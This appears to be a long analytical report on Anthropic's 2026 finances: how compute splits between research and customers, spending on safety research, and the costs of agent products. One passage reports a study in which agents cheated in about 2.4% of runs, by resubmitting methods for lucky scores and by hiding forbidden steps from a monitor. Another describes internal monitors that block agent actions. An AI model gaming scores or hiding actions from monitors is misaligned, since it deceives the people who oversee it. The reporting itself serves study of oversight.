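In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and compute expense of $9.863 billion. We can make a first estimate of research's share by assuming a 70% margin, with compute as the only cost of serving customers and all other compute going to research. Serving customers then took 30% of revenue, or $5.09 billion, which leaves $4.78 billion for research, or 48% of compute expense.

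| Assumed margin on serving customers | Serving compute | Research compute | Research share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | $9.8 billion | Almost nothing | Under 1% |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| 70% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 75% | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion | 57% |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |
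| 85% | $2.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 74% |

Each additional percentage point of margin shifts about $170 million of compute spending from customers to research, which raises research's share by 1.7 percentage points. The 40% margin in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is impossible for this quarter, because serving customers would then have cost more than all the compute Anthropic used.

The rows from 70% to 80% are the most plausible. Sacra reports that customers who pay by usage provided 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscribers the other 21%. If usage-based sales had a margin of 85% and subscriptions broke even, the overall margin was 67%. If subscriptions instead had a margin of 50%, the overall margin was 78%.

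The two simplifying assumptions matter as well, and so does the price of short-term compute. Starting from a margin of 75% and a research share of 57%, each of these changes on its own would move the answer:

- If a tenth of the cost of serving customers was something other than compute, such as support staff, research's share rises to 61%.
- If free users, office work by employees and idle machines took a tenth of all compute, it falls to 47%.
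- If the 75% margin reflects long-term compute prices, while short-term compute cost 50% more, the result depends on who used the expensive machines. Spreading the extra cost evenly over all uses gives research 48%. If customers' requests ran on the short-term machines first, research gets only 40%.

Two of these changes at once could push research's share below 40%. The share would exceed two-thirds only if the whole business, including subscriptions, had a margin close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for the API. About half is the most reasonable single guess, which would mean research compute cost roughly $4.9 billion in three months. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025, even though research's share of compute has probably fallen.

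The same method suggests where the additional compute went after the Series H. Compute expense rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters. If the margin was 75% in both, about $1.4 billion of the increase went to serving additional customer requests and the remaining $3.0 billion to research and other internal uses. If the margin fell from 80% to 70%, perhaps because of price cuts and expensive short-term capacity, customers accounted for $2.8 billion and internal uses for $1.5 billion.

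## How much goes to safety and interpretability research?

Safety research used 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical, safety research used about $300 million of compute in the third quarter, or 3% of the company's compute expense. Reports on the prospectus give no budget or headcount for safety research. No separate figure for interpretability was found.

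### The week of 13 July

Anthropic released the data on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of its research Claude does and how closely the company supervises its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic also published its methods and encouraged other developers to release comparable numbers. Compute suits such comparisons because outsiders could check it. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

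The 6% appears in a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), which also gives safety's share of the research that Claude led as 12%. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from broad instructions and people only supervise. If such tasks used a quarter of research compute, safety's share of the other three-quarters would be 4%. Safety's share may be higher in Claude-led research because safety researchers hand more of their work to Claude than their colleagues do, or because people still lead the biggest training runs, which use a lot of compute mainly to make models more capable.

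Converting the 6% into dollars requires an estimate of how much compute went to research. The table uses the third-quarter compute expense of $9.86 billion.

| Research's share of all compute | Research compute | Safety research at 6% | Safety's share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $3.9 billion | $240 million | 2.4% |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | $300 million | 3% |
| 67% | $6.6 billion | $390 million | 4% |

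These amounts assume that safety researchers' chips cost as much per hour as everyone else's, and that one week in July is representative of three months. The second assumption is shakier, because safety's share of research compute can change even when safety teams use the same amount. Suppose they use 6 units every week and all research together uses 100, including 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and those 40 units go to customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, although safety teams still use 6 units.

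The compute share also leaves out staff. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its total safety effort. This caution is reasonable, since a company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still report 6% of its compute. But Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a headcount, which would be much easier to produce than a classification of a week's computing jobs.

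### A narrow definition and a broad one

The 6% figure also depends on what Anthropic counted as safety research. According to PyTorchKR, an outside check would need the category definitions and a chance to rerun the classifier (the software that sorted the jobs) on a random sample.

A narrow definition covers only work whose main purpose is to learn how to make AI systems safer. A broad one adds everything else Anthropic does to prevent harm from its models, including routine work that produces no new knowledge.

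| Activity | Narrow | Broad | How it also helps the business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Yes | Yes | Customers want models that follow instructions and do not make things up |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | It can reveal why a model makes mistakes |
| Testing models before release | Only to develop new tests | Yes | Tests find faults before customers do |
| Watching AI agents at work | Only to develop new methods | Yes | It protects Anthropic's own systems |
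| Filters against misuse | Only to develop new methods | Yes | They reduce legal and political risk |
| Security against theft of models | No | Yes | A stolen model would help competitors |
| Access for outside evaluators | No | Yes | It may reassure customers and regulators |
| Lobbying for safety laws | No | Arguably | Rules can also bind competitors |

Some of the routine work is done on a very large scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, and that a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. If checking each decision cost a cent, the first system would cost over $10 million a month. Anthropic would need something like it just to protect its own servers, since about 30,000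 agents were working at once on its busiest internal platform.

The last column of the table matters for the pledge of 28 May. Training Claude to stop inventing facts both reduces an alignment failure and improves a product. A strict reader would count as safety research only work that a purely commercial company would not have paid for, but nobody can measure that from outside. That test would also exclude some of the most useful safety research, because useful research often improves the product.

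Anthropic (2026) uses an even broader definition in its Public Benefit Report, where it measures itself against five goals. The first is solving the technical problems of AI safety. The others are universal safety practices backed by law, stronger democracy and global stability, prosperity, and benefits that everyone shares. Spending on any of these would serve the company's stated purpose, but only the first fits the phrase "safety and interpretability research".

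In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, then publish the share of compute that went to making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66% for a company developing at full speed and 20% for one that has agreed to slow down. They argue that a simple version of the system would have too many loopholes, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error would be small next to a 66% share but as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

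### Ten failures and $4 an hour

Some alignment research costs very little. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested in August whether AI agents could do part of it on their own. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The researchers chose ten failures that others had already learned to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

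For each failure, the agents worked on a small open model with 2 billion to 7 billion internal numbers. The process had five steps:

1. Four agents searched the research literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
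4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and posted it on a leaderboard, and the agents tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes. If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the three test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and does nothing on the other scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it one-third, so an agent could not win by fixing only the easiest test. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

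The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people averaging 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

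The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Agents cheated in about 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the monitor.

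Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid each human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about $375 at the roughly $5 an hour that Anthropic originally paid SpaceX for a chip. The total would be about $1,300 for one failure and $13,000 for all ten, not counting the literature search, the scoring, the later trials and the researchers' own pay.

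At that price, $300 million would pay for more than 20,000 repeats of the whole experiment, so most of Anthropic's safety compute must go to something else, presumably experiments on much larger models. The study also includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and with only about 2,400 training examples they came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Anthropic can use this kind of research directly in its products.

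It works because a computer can score the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) warns that people and agents may miss the same mistakes on safety questions that have no such score. A company could then feel sure that it had aligned a model when it had not. If that is right, agents can now do the cheapest part of safety research, while the expensive part, careful human judgment, barely shows up in a share of compute.

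### Looking inside a model

Interpretability needs a lot of that judgment. A well-documented example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, before the Series H. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrived at particular answers.

A model's internal numbers are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated calculations. The researchers trained a second, simpler system to imitate Claude's calculations using about 30 million "features", each usually representing one recognisable idea. They then mapped which features affected which others. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. To check the map, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered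 Sacramento.

The replacement system has to learn from a huge number of Claude's own calculations, which takes chips, and each new and larger model needs a new replacement system. People also have to read the maps. In a summary of the work, Anthropic said that understanding the map for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Checking millions of answers would require a company to automate most of this work.

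A month later, in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set the field a target of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He did not give a budget for it.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Independent people with access to Anthropic's records could check how much safety and interpretability research it does. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

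Anthropic had said in September that such evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like the compute share, so METR's staff could become the first outsiders to check the 6%. The value of this safety measure has almost nothing to do with its price, since six visitors cost little compared with $300 million of compute.

METR has already shown some independence. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research over the past year, attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

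In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the true figure is below 50%, because Anthropic would have given its researchers more compute as AI made them faster. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles progress.

Tadepalli's model describes progress in AI software generally, but safety research also needs both researchers and experiments. If something like it holds for safety research, the cheap agents in the August study are a reason to give that research more compute, because thousands of agents are of limited use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

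### What a delay costs

Some of Anthropic's largest safety costs may not appear in a research budget. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

Researchers or customers can use the chips during the delay, so they aren't necessarily wasted. The main cost is that Anthropic will probably start selling the new model later. At the third quarter's pace, the company takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay costs about $780 million in sales, more than twice the estimated cost of safety compute for a whole quarter. The 10% is only an illustration, and some of those sales may be postponed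 rather than lost.

The benefit may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, AI Futures Project forecasters estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But they were measuring only the delay in dangerous capabilities, and six weeks of better security could still be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the next model.

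Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Each model it holds back has already cost money to train and earns less than it could. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait would slow the company noticeably, since Claude was leading 26% of its measured research work by August.

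Anthropic had already accepted a cost of this kind when it first offered Claude Mythos only to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups to support the project. Credits cost the company less than their face value. If each dollar of sales takes 25 cents of compute to serve, $100 million of credits would cost $25 million to honour.

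More costs of this sort could come soon. Rijo found new language in the November prospectus about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules for increasingly capable models. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety requirements. The cost of meeting them would fall partly on research, and partly on security and postponed sales.

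### Twenty percent and one third

In July 2023 OpenAI made the industry's best-known promise about safety spending. It set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team.

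The words "up to that point" made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later. Twenty units would have met the pledge but made up only 2% of OpenAI's compute by then.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave it anything close to the promised 20% and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He then joined Anthropic to continue similar research.

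The same month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and two dozen co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their list included honesty, interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is closer to the broad definition than the narrow one.

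Anthropic made neither promise, but both can serve as a scale for its July figure.

| | OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Anthropic, one week of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 20% | At least one third | 6% |
| Share of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI research and development budget | Compute used for research and development |
| What it covers | Alignment of superintelligence | Safety and ethical use | Safety research, as Anthropic classified it |
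| Status | Reportedly unmet | A recommendation | A measurement |

Twenty percent of all Anthropic's compute in the third quarter would have been about $2 billion, nearly seven times the estimate of $300 million. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI's actual pledge, which would have fallen as a share of total compute as the company grew.

Comparing Anthropic with the one-third target requires a figure for its whole research budget, including pay. A chart by Buntz's magazine, R&D World, puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, or 57% of its operating expenses. A third of that spending is $3.2 billion. If half of Anthropic's compute went to research in those months, and 6% of that research compute went to safety, the safety share was about $270 million. To meet the target, the company would also have needed to spend $3 billion on safety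 from the remaining $5.3 billion for salaries, data and other research costs, or 57% of that remainder. Nothing in the reports on Anthropic's accounts suggests a share that high, and the company is very unlikely to have met the target on the narrow definition.

Since 2024 the discussion has moved away from fixed percentages. Anthropic now presents its compute share as one of several measurements that outsiders could verify, and expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together. Bengio has become more pessimistic about the companies. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to their safety-minded staff. If many of them left, a company's compute share could stay the same while the research got worse.

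### Is Anthropic a safe AI company?

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if it could not show that a model was safe. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

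Mowshowitz had come to a similar view from the October prospectus. He found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his reading, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that the company would let in outside evaluators but would not slow down alone.

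Amodei had replied to such criticism in October, after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's mission. The list included $500 billion of compute deals, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and the loss of the unilateral commitments. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei calls the spending ordinary business and defends the new safety policy as necessary flexibility, but concedes that the company handled some other matters badly. He argues that Anthropic can improve practices across the industry only if its models are among the best.

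He also lists choices that he says cost the company a great deal, including strict filters against biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Almost none of this would appear in a budget for safety research. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

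Anthropic has argued for years that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The document that describes Claude's intended character, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), calls this strategy "a calculated bet".

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that the bet might be moral, but says that anyone who makes it has a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it necessary, and that Anthropic falls short of that duty. Anthropic's own alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to the newsletter The State of AI. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

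The training delay of 30 November is evidence against part of the critics' case, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. The delay is also hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's prediction a month earlier. But six weeks is a short delay, and the company did not restore a general promise to stop.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, suggests that a small safety budget today could make sense if Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. Devoting all of its research compute to safety for one month would provide as much safety compute as nearly 17 months at 6%. CA23 doubts the plan would work, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. Anthropic could switch its chips to safety work within hours, but its researchers could not do 17 months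 of thinking in one, so the plan depends on AI agents doing most of the research, including the parts nobody yet knows how to score.

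## What does it cost to scale Claude Code, Cowork and partnerships?

Answering customers' requests cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Selling Claude and running the company cost up to twice as much, and part of that probably went to the cloud providers that resell Claude. Revenue covered both, so the Series H probably helped the products mainly by backing chip orders that Anthropic had to place before its customers paid.

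### What the two products do

A programmer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug. According to Sacra, it reads the project's code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and hands over the changes for review. Patience (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that by February 2026 Claude Code's run-rate revenue, meaning its current revenue projected over a year, was more than $2.5 billion. That was about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time.

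Cowork does similar work on office files. Galileo Research's *Anthropic investment memo* (2026) described it in May as a Mac program that could sort downloads, convert files, pull data out of screenshots and draft reports in folders the user had chosen. It ran inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and needed permission to access anything else.

In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat in the main Claude app, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. They can now give Claude a long task or schedule a recurring one without opening a separate tool. A request that once produced a single reply may now start an agent, for the same monthly fee. Usage limits cap how much each subscriber can cost Anthropic, but the average cost could still rise.

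### Why an agent uses so much compute

A chat reply usually takes one call to the model, but an agent needs a new call after every step because its next action depends on the result of the last one. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call contains the record of the task so far, including the instructions, files and test results. That record gets longer with every step.

Suppose a chat question comes to 1,000 tokens and the reply to 500. A bug fix takes 40 calls. The first call contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, the model writes 500 tokens in each call, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, including those 500. Over the whole task the model reads

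40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 2,360,000 tokens

and writes 20,000. The table applies the prices that Sacra lists. Anthropic charges less for text the model has already processed, and the last column assumes that such text costs a tenth of the normal price.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Chat reply | Bug fix, full price | Bug fix, reused text at a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
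| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.7 cents | $4.92 | $0.85 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1.4 cents | $9.84 | $1.70 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 3.5 cents | $24.60 | $4.24 |

The bug fix costs about 700 times as much as the chat reply at full price, and about 120 times as much with the discount. Prices include profit, so they overstate the cost of the chips, but the ratios are a fair guide to how much more compute the agent needs. Longer tasks get expensive quickly, because doubling the calls from 40 to 80 would more than triple the tokens the model reads, to 7.9 million.

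Token use varies widely between real tasks. In one biology project that Anthropic described in September, about 950 agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. That is about 221,000 tokens per agent, less than a tenth of what the bug fix above used, though the count may leave out text that the agents read more than once. At Opus 5.5 prices, those 210 million tokens would have cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on how many were read and how many were written.

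Because agents work without anyone typing, a customer's bill can grow without any new users. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, which makes the story somewhat doubtful. The underlying worry that businesses will switch to cheaper models is more credible, and Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls that risk "existential" in the same article.

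### Serving, staff and acquisitions

Kahn gives the $2.4 billion as the first-half cost of the tokens Anthropic served to customers. He also reports $9.7 billion of compute for research and development, which cannot be right, because all of Anthropic's compute in those months cost $8.9 billion. His figure is almost certainly the total research and development expense, including pay. R&D World put that total at $9.74 billion. Subtracting the token cost and the research and development expense from operating expenses leaves the cost of everything else.

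| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Share of operating expenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers' tokens | 2.4 | 14% |
| Research and development | 9.7 | 57% |
| Sales, marketing, administration and other costs | 4.8 (d) | 29% |
| Total | 17.0 (d) | 100% |

The (d) again marks derived figures, and rounding explains why the rows fall slightly short of the total.

Anthropic's serving costs rose 135% in a year, from about $1.0 billion, while its revenue rose 14-fold. In the first half of 2025, it spent about 88 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue. Over the following year, each additional dollar of revenue came with only about 9 cents of additional serving costs.

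Kahn's figure is much better than some analysts expected. In June, Rolfes (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, suggested that heavy API users might yield a margin of only 15% to 25%, and light subscribers more than 60%. If all usage-based sales had earned a 25% margin and all subscriptions 60%, serving customers would have cost about $11 billion in the half-year, more than the whole compute bill. Kahn's figure fits SemiAnalysis's far higher estimates. It also means that serving customers took only about 27% of first-half compute. If the cost per dollar of revenue stayed the same in the third quarter, research and internal uses took nearly three-quarters of that quarter's compute, rather than the half that a 70% margin implies.

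The engineers who build Claude Code and Cowork probably fall mostly under research and development, alongside the people who train models and study their safety. Reports on the accounts do not separate these groups. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives a headcount of about 5,300 and first-half stock-based pay of $2.2 billion, or around $415,000 per employee in six months. At that rate, and assuming salary and other costs add $400,000 per person a year, another 1,000 product staff would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every 11 or 12 days in the third quarter.

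Acquisitions would not appear in the table when they happen, because a company that buys another records the purchase as an asset, and only part of the price becomes an expense, usually over several years. Cash deals reduce the bank balance, but any made by the summer must be part of the roughly $10 billion of investors' money that Anthropic had used on everything since its founding.

### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

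Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company they already use, which keeps part of the payment. Patience writes that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, a method called gross reporting. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main seller in comparable deals and counts only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company is the main provider of the service.

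Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud that keeps $20, and serving the customer costs Anthropic $15.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of serving the customer | $15 | $15 |
| Gross margin | 85% | 81% |
| Sales cost paid to the cloud | $20 | None |
| Left for everything else | $65 | $65 |

Anthropic keeps the same $65 either way, but gross reporting raises its revenue and gross margin. It also raises the ratio of revenue to compute expense, because the $20 counts as revenue but isn't spent on chips.

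Rolfes also says that Anthropic reports these sales gross. Both analysts wrote in June, four months before the prospectus became public, and later reports on the filing do not quote its policy on cloud sales or give a total for sales and marketing. The first-half figures are consistent with their accounts. Serving costs of 15 cents per dollar leave little room for commissions, and $4.8 billion is a lot for a company with 5,300 people to spend on sales and administration. This evidence is circumstantial, and the $4.8 billion is only an upper limit on what the cloud providers received. If a third of revenue came through them and they kept 20%, they received about $1.1 billion.

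These clouds also rent chips to Anthropic, so Amazon can receive part of a customer's payment as a commission on the sale and another part as rent for the compute.

Anthropic's direct spending on other partners looks small. It committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to the Claude Partner Network, which pays for training, technical support and joint marketing with firms that help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic spent more than that on compute every day in the third quarter. The consulting firms do much of the expensive work themselves, so Anthropic does not have to hire all the people who install its products. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC builds it into client projects. Anthropic also has a multi-year, $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake, but this involves selling Claude to Snowflake's customers and is probably more a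 source of revenue than a cost.

New products can also drive partners away. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal.

### What the products pay for

In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based sales brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, or 21%. Usage-based sales were about $13.2 billion in the third quarter, roughly as much as in the first half. Subscriptions brought in about $3.7 billion that quarter, compared with $3.2 billion in the first half.

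Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of revenue left in the first half after paying the cost of serving its customers. That covered 95% of its other costs, including safety research.

Competition could shrink that surplus. Nolan attributes about $600 million in lost third-quarter revenue to price cuts and discounts. Without them, revenue would have risen by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so they reduced the quarter's growth by about a tenth. They account for only about a sixth of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute, from $2.08 to $1.72.

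Lower prices also affect how much compute Anthropic has to buy. If it halves the price of a token, customers must use twice as many tokens for revenue to stay the same, and serving those tokens takes twice the compute unless the models have become more efficient. A price cut may cost Anthropic little if it comes with a model that is cheaper to run, but a cut made only to match a rival directly reduces the surplus.

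The discounts for multi-year contracts help bring in contracted future revenue, which rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September.

Anthropic could lose more revenue by enforcing its own rules. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, about three to four times the effect of the price cuts. Stricter enforcement would free some compute for other customers, but unless they used it, Anthropic would lose far more in sales than it saved on chips.

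### Is "scale the products" a separate use of money?

In the accounts, the cost of scaling products and partnerships is partly separate from the cost of compute. Sales, marketing and administration cost up to twice as much as serving customers in the first half. More chips would not replace the people who sell Claude or the cloud providers that distribute it.

But Anthropic needs little money in advance for these costs. Cloud providers take their commissions out of customers' payments, and Anthropic can hire salespeople gradually as revenue grows. A funding round is much more useful for compute, which the company has to order a year or more ahead.

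Most of the growth also seems to come from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who spent $1 a year earlier now spend about $9. Total quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold over a similar, though not identical, period, so roughly three-quarters of it may come from customers who were already paying. Anthropic needs compute to serve those customers' extra requests, but far less sales effort than it would need to get the same revenue from new customers.

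Scaling also requires spending on research compute. Companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new model does a task better, so Claude Code depends on Anthropic continuing to train strong models. Product improvements such as better menus and file handling would not make up for a weaker model for long.

The third use in the May announcement is therefore mostly another reason to buy compute. Staff, sales and partners also cost money, but they require less capital. Anthropic's plans would make compute even more important. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks. Such an assignment could take thousands of model calls, compared with 40 for the bug fix.
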